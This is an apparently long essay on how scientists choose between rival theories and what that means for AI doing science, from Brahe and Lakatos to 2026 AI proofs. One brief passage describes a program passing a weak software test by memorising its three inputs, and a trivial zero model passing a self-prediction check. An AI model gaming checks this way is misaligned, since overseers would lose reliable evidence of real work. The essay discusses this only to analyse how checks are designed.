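In the 1580s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's. This was possible in both Copernicus's arrangement and Brahe's, but not in Ptolemy's.

The obvious way to choose between Copernicus's moving earth and Brahe's stationary one was to look for stellar parallax. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. Brahe, the best observer of his time, found no shift. A Copernican had to reply that the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible. Brahe answered that stars so distant would have to be absurdly large to look as big as they do. He assumed that a star's visible disc shows its true size, but the disc is an effect of the eye and the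 atmosphere. His argument was good apart from this auxiliary assumption, and nobody then had a way to find out that it was false.

Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax in 1838. The star he chose moves back and forth by about 0.6 arcseconds, roughly a hundredth of what Brahe's instruments could detect. Patel writes that under a naive rule of falsification, astronomers would have had to wait until 1838 to know that Brahe was wrong. But James Bradley had already found good evidence of the earth's motion in the late 1720s, when he noticed that all stars shift slightly each year because of the earth's speed.

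But most astronomers had already decided by then. Kepler had made the sun-centred system far more accurate, and Newton had explained the planets, falling bodies and the tides with one theory. The physicist Michael Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel that he finds this unification the most compelling reason, though he doesn't claim to know the whole answer. Accuracy and scope settled the dispute a century before parallax was observed, but neither had favoured Copernicus in 1543. A rule that scored the two theories that year could easily have chosen the wrong one. Kuhn points out that if Kepler had not found other reasons to prefer Copernicus, nobody would have made the improvements that later justified the choice.

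### New predictions and patches

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to take this into account by judging how a theory develops. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) compares research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of claims. Scientists protect the core by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

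Lakatos used to tell his students an imaginary story about a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When nobody finds the second planet, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides it, and a satellite is sent to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds none, he questions the theory behind its instruments. The astronomer never gives up Newton's theory, but each step makes a new prediction that could have been a triumph. Newton's real programme had many such triumphs. For example, Edmond Halley used it to predict correctly that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758.

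Lakatos's favourite example of justified stubbornness began in 1815, when the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Many elements came close, but chlorine did not. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, whose measurements put chlorine at about 35.5, declared that the idea had no foundation. Jean de Marignac accepted the measurements but replied that imperfect experimental methods might still explain the differences. Prout's supporters suspected that chlorine samples were impure, but no chemical procedure removed the impurity. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights are only averages. He was right, but his subsequent theories about how to separate the components were wrong.

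The false assumption was that chemistry can always separate two different pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and others realised that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving almost identically in chemical reactions. These variants are isotopes. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest have a weight close to 37, which gives the average that Stas had measured:

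0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

Lakatos writes that Prout knew about the anomalies and blamed impure samples, but in a later version of the paper he admitted that the real Prout had denied there were any anomalies and had put chlorine at exactly 36. Prout was not entirely right either, since most atoms also contain neutrons and their weights are not exactly whole numbers. Even so, chemists who rejected Prout's idea because of Stas's correct measurements were giving up something close to the truth.

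Lakatos's distinction, however, sets no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that he often insisted that such programmes can recover. For decades, Prout's programme made little progress on chlorine, and the search for Vulcan had little success either. A machine that applied the distinction in 1890 could have reported that both were struggling, but it could not have predicted which one would recover.

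### The ether after Michelson and Morley

Nineteenth-century physicists assumed that light is a wave in an invisible substance, the ether, much as sound is a wave in air. If the earth moves through the ether, light should take slightly different times to travel the same distance along the earth's motion and across it. Albert Michelson looked for this difference in 1881 and again, with Edward Morley and a better instrument, in 1887. They found no difference of the expected size.

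Nielsen says that Michelson and Morley were testing rival theories of the ether against each other, and that their result ruled out only some of them. Textbooks often present the experiment as disproving the ether, but the result was still compatible with the earth dragging the ether along with it. In the 1920s the physicist Dayton Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California, where he hoped the dragging would be weaker, and thought he had detected an ether wind. Others later traced his result mostly to temperature differences in the apparatus. Michelson believed in the ether until he died in 1931.

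The physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether in his theory by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through it. The earth's speed around the sun, about 30 kilometres a second, would shorten its diameter by only about 6 centimetres, and rulers would shrink in proportion. In 1905 Einstein obtained the same equations without needing the ether. He started from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and everyone measures the same speed of light.

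Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories at first fitted the known data about equally well. Nielsen mentions a later test involving muons, short-lived particles that form high in the atmosphere. Nearly all of them should decay before they reach the ground, but measurements around 1940 showed that they last longer, by the amount that relativity predicts for fast-moving particles. A defender of Lorentz could have replied that motion through the ether slows down decay too. But they would have to assume this separately for every kind of force, whereas in Einstein's theory the slowing follows from the nature of time.

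Most physicists preferred Einstein's theory before the muon evidence was available, because it assumed less and led to new results, such as E = mc². Lakatos observes that people came to regard the 1887 experiment as decisive only after this success.

### Bayesian comparison

Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much a failure should count. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, compares two theories like this:

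new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)

Suppose that after Neptune's discovery, an astronomer gives odds of 20 to 1 that a hidden planet is disturbing Mercury. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the planet exists, each search has a probability d of finding it, so a search fails with probability 1 − d. If there is no planet, the search always fails. After n failed searches the odds are therefore

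20 × (1 − d)ⁿ

| Failed searches | Odds if each search would find it 70% of the time | Odds if each would find it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 | 16.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.54 to 1 | 14.6 to 1 |
| 29 | practically zero | 0.94 to 1 |

The astronomer should stop betting on the planet after three failures if the searches are good, but only after 29 if they are poor. The rule works in both cases, but it doesn't determine how good the searches are. Swift made this argument himself after another eclipse search failed in 1883, pointing out that he had once searched a region thoroughly on three occasions and missed a comet that somebody else discovered there a few days later.

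The formula also assumes that the searches fail independently. Suppose instead that half of the original 20 is for a planet that each search would find 70% of the time, and the other half is for a swarm of bodies too small to see. After n failures the odds are

10 × 0.3ⁿ + 10

which never fall below 10 to 1, however many searches fail. When Le Verrier replaced the planet with small bodies, he made his idea much harder to refute in the same way. Whether this was a reasonable refinement or an excuse depends on how probable the swarm was to begin with.

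Bayes's rule automatically penalises one kind of excuse. A hidden planet could have had almost any mass and orbit, so it could have explained almost any movement of Mercury's orbit. If every value from 0 to 100 arcseconds per century was equally likely, the chance of a value within half an arcsecond of the observed 43 was 1%. General relativity predicts 43 and can't be adjusted to give another value, so under relativity the chance was close to 100%. The observation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of relativity by about 100, even though both theories can accommodate it. The arithmetic thus produces something close to Lakatos's preference for risky predictions.

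But the rule compares only the theories that somebody has given it. Until 1915 nobody could have put general relativity on the list.

### The shortest description

A second formal rule is to choose the theory that gives the shortest total description of the data. It adds up two lengths, measured in bits:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data when described with the theory's help

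A simple theory that fits badly needs a long list of corrections, while a complicated theory that fits perfectly is itself long. The best theory is the one for which the combined length of theory and corrections is shortest. This rule is equivalent to Bayes's rule if shorter theories count as more probable in advance, and it defines simplicity precisely enough to program. Djajadikerta cites AI Feynman, a program that looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of data. It recovered all 100 equations in a test taken from a famous physics course, while earlier software found 71. But these equations were already known and, as with BACON, people had already chosen the variables.

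Applying the rule to one puzzle at a time can select a wrong theory, as Mercury's orbit shows. A hidden planet like Vulcan takes seven numbers to describe, one for its mass and six for its orbit. At three digits each, that is 21 digits, or about 70 bits. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed a change to Newton's law that takes fewer bits. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Hall changed the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016. The eight extra digits add about 27 bits, and the new law gives Mercury's 43 arcseconds. On Mercury's orbit alone, the rule therefore ranks Hall's law above Vulcan. But Hall's law was wrong too, and better calculations of the moon's motion ruled it out within about ten years.

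A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in. General relativity is longer in the mathematics Newton used than in the mathematics of curved spaces. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough data. But major theories have often competed over a small amount of data, and then the translation can add more bits than explaining an anomaly saves. Kuhn's two ways of measuring the simplicity of Copernicus's system are an informal example of this.

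A program can also satisfy a badly stated version of the rule without describing anything. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies programs that look for simplified models of complicated systems. A common test is whether the simplified variables predict their own future. The paper tried a model that replaces every state of the system with zero. Because zero stays zero, the model predicts its future perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. A rule that rewards only simplicity and self-prediction would rank this empty model above every real one. A second test rejected the model every time, but it checks whether a model preserves quantities chosen in advance, and in these experiments people chose them.

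Consistency is probably the criterion that suits machines best, because checking it is largely mathematics. The same paper lists four ideas in particle physics that theorists justified by proof long before experiments confirmed them. Without something like the Higgs boson, for example, the existing theory gave probabilities above 100% for certain high-energy collisions. Machines that can prove difficult theorems should be good at finding such contradictions, though resolving them is harder, as Zahavy argues. Consistency can also favour the wrong theory, as it would have in 1543 by favouring Ptolemy over Copernicus.

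### Could a machine judge how good a search was?

Both formal rules leave the most difficult judgements to whoever supplies the numbers. In the Vulcan example, the main judgement is how likely a search would be to find the planet if it existed. A machine could calculate much of this by adding artificial planets of different sizes to photographs of the sky, running the search on them and counting how many it finds. With enough photographs, its estimate would probably be better than an astronomer's impression.

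This method covers only the ways of failing that somebody has thought of. It would not reveal that Vulcan might be a swarm unless the machine also simulated swarms. Similarly, the chemists who tried to purify chlorine could have measured how often their procedures removed known impurities, but the result would have made them far too confident, because an isotope was unlike any impurity they knew. To estimate the chance that an unknown assumption is false, a machine would need something like an experienced scientist's sense of which assumptions tend to fail.

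Language models are trained on accounts of many such failures, so they might have acquired this sense. They might also just have memorized how famous disputes ended. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a small test of a related ability. A model with 20 billion weights, which is small by current standards, had to pick which of two rival proposals reinterprets the existing theory, meaning that it keeps the theory's predictions but assumes less. The test used three historical disputes and two invented ones. The researchers ran each dispute 12 times with the original names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

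| Dispute | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two made-up disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| **All 60 trials** | **87%** | **48%** | **53%** |

The model did well when the names were shown. With the names hidden, it still got relativity right every time, apparently because the formula identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. In the other cases it did no better than chance, choosing correctly in 17 of 48 trials. The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as if it is recalling the answer rather than judging.

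That is plausible for quasicrystals, but it doesn't explain why the model's accuracy fell even further on the made-up disputes, which were presumably not in its training data. Ordinary names may contain useful hints, or replacing them may make a text harder to follow. The paper notes that changing names affects how well models do school arithmetic. Sixty trials of five disputes provide much less evidence than sixty different disputes would, and the paper does not claim that the result applies more widely. The test is a good reason not to count a model's verdict on a famous controversy as evidence of judgement, but it provides little evidence of what the best current models can do.

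### Backing several theories at once

If nobody can reliably tell which theory will win, a scientific community can work on more than one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that it should do so even when everyone agrees which theory is better. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, until Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the numbers. If all chemists follow the evidence perfectly, they all work on phlogiston before the experiment and all switch to oxygen once the news has spread. Putting everyone on one theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced is a foolish risk for the community, even though each chemist is being rational.

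Kitcher's mathematical example has N scientists and two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n of them use a method, it succeeds with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k is how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed. The best number to assign to the better method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

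Suppose there are 20 scientists, k is 0.1, and the two methods have p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. By the formula, about 13.5 scientists should use the better method. The chance of success is 59% if 13 use the better method and 7 the worse one, but 52% if all 20 use the better method, because the last few people add so little. With five scientists, all of them should use the better method. Kitcher also considers projects that need a critical mass of people before they make much progress. A community too small to staff two of these properly should concentrate on one.

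He thinks that chemistry benefited from the few people, such as Joseph Priestley, who tried every way to save the phlogiston theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. But a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which turned out to be largely right.

People produce this variety partly by disagreeing. Kuhn thought that having criteria without an exact rule had the advantage of letting reasonable people disagree, which a "shared algorithm" would prevent (quoted in a University of Washington course handout). Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions and not only on an invisible hand.

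Machines could easily lose this variety. If a thousand copies of one model applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all switch theories at the same time. Patel concludes that a society of AI scientists will need individuals with their own biases who pursue their ideas for decades. Alternatively, developers could assign some copies to the less promising theory. A copy can work on it because someone instructed it to, even though a person may resent spending a career on an idea that everyone considers inferior.

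Somebody would still have to estimate each theory's prospects. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* mentions that the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model. One weakness of the model is that it treats these prospects as known. But dividing effort requires less accurate judgement than picking a winner. Suppose the community in the example underestimates the worse method's chance of success as 0.15 instead of 0.3. It then assigns 17 people to the better method and 3 to the other, and its overall chance of success falls only from 59% to 57%.

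## What simultaneous and delayed discoveries show

In Kitcher's example, a community deliberately puts several people on the same problem. Scientists have often ended up on the same problem by accident and made the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases. According to the technology writer Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. Five men each claimed to have invented the steamboat, and six claimed to have applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

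In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) calls these cases "multiples", of which he had collected 264. He argues that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough scientists are paying attention to the problem. In his view, a genius does what a larger number of less talented scientists would eventually have done.

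If Merton is right, discovery depends mostly on accumulated knowledge. A machine that has read everything should then find whatever is ready to be discovered, and many competent machines could replace one genius. This would be a reason to expect research to be automated early.

### Darwin and Wallace

The most famous multiple discovery is natural selection. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and more offspring are born than can survive. Variants that suit their surroundings therefore become more common, and over enough generations this can produce new species. Charles Darwin worked this out by the end of the 1830s but did not publish it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting animals in what is now Indonesia, had the same idea and sent Darwin an essay about it. Darwin's friends presented papers by both men in London that July, and *On the Origin of Species*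 came out in 1859.

Darwin and Wallace had similar background knowledge. Both had read the geologist Charles Lyell, who argued in the early 1830s that slow, ordinary processes had shaped the earth over a very long time. Both knew that extinct animals often resemble the living animals of the same region, and both had seen on their travels how one species gives way to a similar one from place to place. Both had also read Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food supply.

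Darwin and Wallace also knew that breeders had produced very different animals by choosing which ones to mate. Darwin made breeding his main analogy for what happens in nature, while Wallace argued in his 1858 essay that we can't infer anything about wild animals from domestic ones, since many domestic animals could not survive in the wild. So there was more than one way to reach the idea of natural selection.

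An online essay, *Do It Like Darwin*, argues that all the pieces of the theory of natural selection were already in the scientific literature, so an AI system that had read it could have put them together without new experiments. A reader objected that Darwin collected much of his evidence himself on the *Beagle* voyage, including evidence about the species of the Galápagos Islands. The essayist had also assumed that Darwin gathered no geological data, but withdrew this when another commenter pointed out that Darwin had started out largely as a geologist. The objections are fair. Darwin and Wallace both reached the idea at that time, but they did so after years of fieldwork, so their example doesn't show that reading would have been enough.

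### Price's chance model

Multiples would also occur if discovery were largely a matter of luck. The historian of science Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, compared discoveries to apples on a tree. Suppose that 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples. On average there is one hand per apple, but some apples attract several hands and others none. If the average number of discoverers per idea is μ, the probability that exactly k people find a given idea follows the Poisson distribution:

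P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

With μ = 1, the chance that nobody finds the idea is 1/e, or 37%. The chance that exactly one person finds it is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Here is how this compares with Merton's cases:

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
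| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The match for two, three and four discoverers is impressive, but it is limited evidence because nobody can count the ideas in the first row and Merton did not count those in the second. The fit therefore depends on assuming a total of 1,000 ideas, which happens to make the expected number of multiples equal to the observed 264. Other chance models, such as ones in which scientists hear about each other's successes and failures, can produce the same pattern of multiples but give different numbers for the ideas that nobody ever finds.

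The last row fits badly, since chance would produce about 4 cases with five or more discoverers and there were 17. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) also found too many discoveries with many discoverers for a Poisson distribution, both in a larger collection of 1,434 multiples compiled by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures. The most likely reason is that some problems attract far more people than others, although historians may also look harder for rival claimants to famous discoveries.

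Li and colleagues also found this pattern in a fourth set of cases, which they identified using the disruption index. A paper scores high on this index when later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that nobody can identify breakthroughs from citation patterns in this way. The criticism doesn't affect the other three sets. But none of the four supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable, because a count of multiples can't show which ideas everyone missed. Their DNA example is also poor, because they describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, who had seen Franklin's data.

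The chance model implies that people miss 37% of the ideas within their reach, which counts against the view that discoveries are inevitable. This is encouraging for automating discovery. If machines made ten times as many attempts as people did, μ would rise from 1 to 10, and the share missed would fall to 0.005%.

This calculation assumes that every idea is equally easy to find, which the last row of the table contradicts. Suppose half of the ideas have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half only 0.1, so that the overall average is still 1. People would then miss 53% of the ideas, and with ten times as many attempts they would still miss 18%, nearly all of them in the second half. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that applies the same model to mathematical proofs, explicitly assumes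 that researchers work in isolation. A thousand copies of one model don't fit this assumption well, because they tend to try the same ideas.

### How often somebody else would have found it

Lists of independent discoveries show that they happen, but not how common they are. Merton noted that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several attempts to measure the rate. In structural biology, where teams deposit nearly every finished protein structure in one database, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies that someone else reached the result first in about 2.5% of projects.

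If the chance that somebody else makes a given discovery is 3% a year, the chance that nobody else makes it in 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. For an important idea that many people are chasing, the yearly chance might be 10%, which lowers the 20-year figure to 12%. New Things Under the Sun concludes that when one scientist misses an idea, others are likely to find it if it looks important in advance, but much less likely to if its importance appears only later.

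The Cold War was a natural experiment because American and Soviet mathematicians had little contact. When it ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Presumably both sides had the necessary knowledge, but only the Soviets had used it.

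In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton replied to such cases more boldly, proposing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made. His evidence included the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many findings that others later rediscovered. This is good evidence that those findings were multiples, but the general claim is hard to refute. A second discoverer confirms it, and if there is none, one can say that the first discoverer's publication made further work unnecessary.

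### Why natural selection took so long

Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687, and Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came 172 years later. Yet natural selection seems a much simpler idea than Newton's theory of gravity. When the biologist Thomas Huxley understood natural selection, he reportedly thought, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" Few people probably felt the same about Newton's theory. There are at least three possible explanations for the delay, and they have different implications for a machine that holds the whole literature.

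Perhaps some background knowledge was missing. Natural selection needs a very long time, and many Europeans before Lyell thought the earth was only a few thousand years old. Naturalists also had far fewer fossils and specimens from distant places. If missing knowledge explains the delay, a machine with all the literature of 1700 would have failed too, but one with the literature of 1840 should have succeeded quickly.

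The dates fit reasonably well. In 1831, a year after Lyell's first volume appeared, the Scottish landowner Patrick Matthew published a version of natural selection in the appendix to a book about timber for warships. But Darwin and Wallace had the idea about 20 years apart, though their work was announced together. According to *Revolutions in Chemistry*, Merton held that discoveries far apart in calendar time can still be simultaneous in "social and cultural time". That makes his theory harder to test. *What's in a name?* objects that the spirit of the time can't explain why people make the same discovery years or decades apart.

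Weak tests are another possible cause. Newton could check his theory with one calculation. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as we are, so gravity should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. The moon should therefore fall towards the earth as far in a minute as a stone falls here in a second, about 4.9 metres, and it does. Darwin had no comparable test. His evidence was circumstantial, and he didn't know how inheritance works. If this explanation is right, a machine might have suggested natural selection early, but it would have been one plausible idea among many. Almost nobody noticed Matthew's version. Much of what Darwin added was evidence from geology, breeding and the distribution of species. A machine could gather the published part of that evidence much faster than he did.

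The third explanation is that people lacked a necessary concept. Many naturalists thought of a species as a fixed type and treated differences between its members as unimportant deviations. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius wrote that the earth had once produced many kinds of creature and that the unfit ones had died out. This resembles natural selection, but Lucretius was describing a single episode in the distant past, not a continuing process that produces new species. If this explanation is right, reading more would not have helped a machine much, because it would have learned the same assumption about species from nearly every book.

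These explanations can all be partly true. A well-read machine has the best chance of shortening a delay when somebody has already published the missing piece. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, published in 1866, showed that inherited factors do not blend together. This would have answered one of the best objections to natural selection, that a useful new trait would be diluted by half in each generation. Few scientists took notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reached similar results. A machine that had read both Darwin and Mendel could have connected them decades earlier, if it had recognised Mendel's paper as important.

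### Why well-read models did not find more

Programs have searched the literature since the 1980s for findings that no one had linked. Language models have read far more than any scientist, but they did not make many such connections when they first appeared. One reason is that a model can read two facts without comparing them. A million findings form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless.

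It is also hard to tell in advance which combinations are worth anything. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, defines the creativity of a combination of ideas as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is how readily it comes to mind, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32, while a routine solution that an expert knows will work scores zero. A highly creative idea is therefore one that is unlikely to come up and that nobody yet knows to be good. Simonton concludes that scientists have to generate such ideas and then test them. A model that simply gives its most probable answer does neither.

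Models also tend to produce similar ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that they keep returning to a narrow range of familiar concepts, and that systems with access to the literature often start from a topic a person supplied, so they can overlook the same ideas people do. In the experiment with twelve models reported in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asking several models for hypotheses produced only slightly more variety than asking one model repeatedly. With so little added variety, the neglected half of the ideas in the earlier example would remain mostly unexplored.

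*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) calls near-identical inventions by different models "inventive multiples", by analogy with multiples in science. Such agreement is weak evidence that an idea is ready for discovery, because the models learned from much the same text. Human multiples have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) attributes them, including the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz, to the convergence of minds that share a culture.

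Explicitly asking for connections seems to help. *Do It Like Darwin* describes a Stanford system that looks for problems with a similar structure in other fields and borrows their solutions. To predict how cells respond to a disturbance, the system proposed a statistical method from economics, based on the similarity between cells responding differently to the same disturbance and consumers responding differently to the same economic policy. Adding this method to an existing model cut one measure of error from 1.65 to 0.13. *Do It Like Darwin* acknowledges that borrowing a technique is a smaller step than Darwin's.

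By late 2026 the puzzle had largely gone away in mathematics, where AI systems had settled several famous conjectures. Earlier models had already read most of the relevant mathematics. The bigger change was that later models could complete tasks many times longer, by METR's measurements, and that reinforcement learning had trained them better to try an approach, check it and try another. This suggests that the earlier models lacked persistence and checking more than knowledge. It also fits the explanation from weak tests, since a proof checker can confirm a new proof almost at once, whereas a model that proposed natural selection in 1840 would still have needed someone to gather Darwin's evidence.

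## Does science give machines enough feedback to learn from?

Fast, reliable checks matter for training as well as discovery. In reinforcement learning, a checker has to score each attempt before the model can learn from it. AI researchers call this cycle of attempting, checking and learning a verification loop.

### The optimistic argument and Patel's reply

Some people expect AI to be unusually good at science because scientists can check their claims by experiment. They point out that reinforcement learning has worked extremely well in programming and mathematics, where a checker can score answers reliably, and they argue that AI should master science in the same way.

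Dwarkesh Patel rejected this argument in 2026. He doesn't dispute the success in programming and mathematics, but he thinks large scientific theories are different because they can take decades or centuries to confirm. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the earth circles the sun. Critics answered that the stars should then show parallax, which nobody measured until 1838. Early evidence can also favour the worse theory, or at least fail to favour the better one, as when Copernicus first published. Astronomers still made progress, which Patel attributes to a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can describe well enough to turn into a reward. He concludes that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train a model to make big conceptual breakthroughs.

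A reader of the essay replied that the lack of a fixed objective is a bigger problem than slow feedback. Reinforcement learning needs such an objective, but scientists in a serious dispute often disagree about what it should be. A checker built on the data of 1543 would have penalised the right answer, and a faster checker would only have trained a model towards the wrong answer sooner.

Patel's argument is convincing for theories on the scale of Copernicus's, but most research is much smaller in scale and gets results much sooner. Human scientists also get slow feedback on major theories, and a physicist may see only a few succeed or fail in a career. Slow feedback therefore makes discovery harder for machines than for people only if people learn more from each case, as Sutskever suspects, or start with better judgement.

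### Speed, cost and what a check rewards

How well a machine can learn from a check depends on the check's speed, its cost, and whether it rewards the right thing. Speed limits how often a learner can correct itself when each correction has to wait for the previous result. The table compares a one-minute software test, a two-week laboratory assay (such as a test of whether a compound kills a bacterium), and the 295 years between Copernicus's book and the first measured stellar parallax.

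| Check | Successive corrections in a year | Time needed for 500 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Software test, 1 minute | 525,600 | About 8 hours |
| Laboratory assay, 2 weeks | 26 | About 19 years |
| Stellar parallax, 295 years | 0.003 | 147,500 years |

Running many checks at once gives a laboratory more information for each revision of its ideas, but it does not allow more revisions. A laboratory that tests 1,000 compounds at a time, 26 times a year, gets 26,000 results but can revise its ideas only 26 times.

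The last row also overstates how long astronomers waited for feedback, because parallax was not the only evidence. Galileo saw the phases of Venus 67 years after Copernicus's book, and Newton's theory came 144 years after it. Still, nobody could train a model on results that arrive decades apart.

Cost limits how many attempts anyone can check. Suppose a software test costs one cent and an assay costs $500 (both figures are invented). Checking 10,000 attempts then costs $100 with the test and $5 million with the assay.

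A quick, easy check can still reward the wrong thing. If a software test tries only three inputs, a program can pass it by memorising three answers. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish may also poison the patient. An astronomer in 1543 could compare a predicted planetary position with the sky on any clear night, but this gave no reason to prefer Copernicus's theory. Astronomers took nearly three centuries to measure parallax, which was direct evidence of the earth's motion.

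### What AI has done where checking is cheap

Mathematics comes closest to having a check that is good in all three ways. Proof checkers such as Lean are programs that test every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. They are fast, cheap to run, and accept only valid proofs, but they can't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. Four results from 2026 show what AI has achieved under these conditions.

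**The unit distance disproof (May).** In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He placed the points on a square grid and got a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a shorter version. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents that version with their comments. Its ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero is enough to refute the conjecture.

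The model started from a known idea. Each point on Erdős's grid corresponds to a number in a system called the Gaussian integers, and his construction uses more and more prime numbers within that one system. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model Fable, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. His announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero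 number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two points end up in the same place.

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

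On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that for a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximation is extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The proof has a Lean certificate. But Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release so far.

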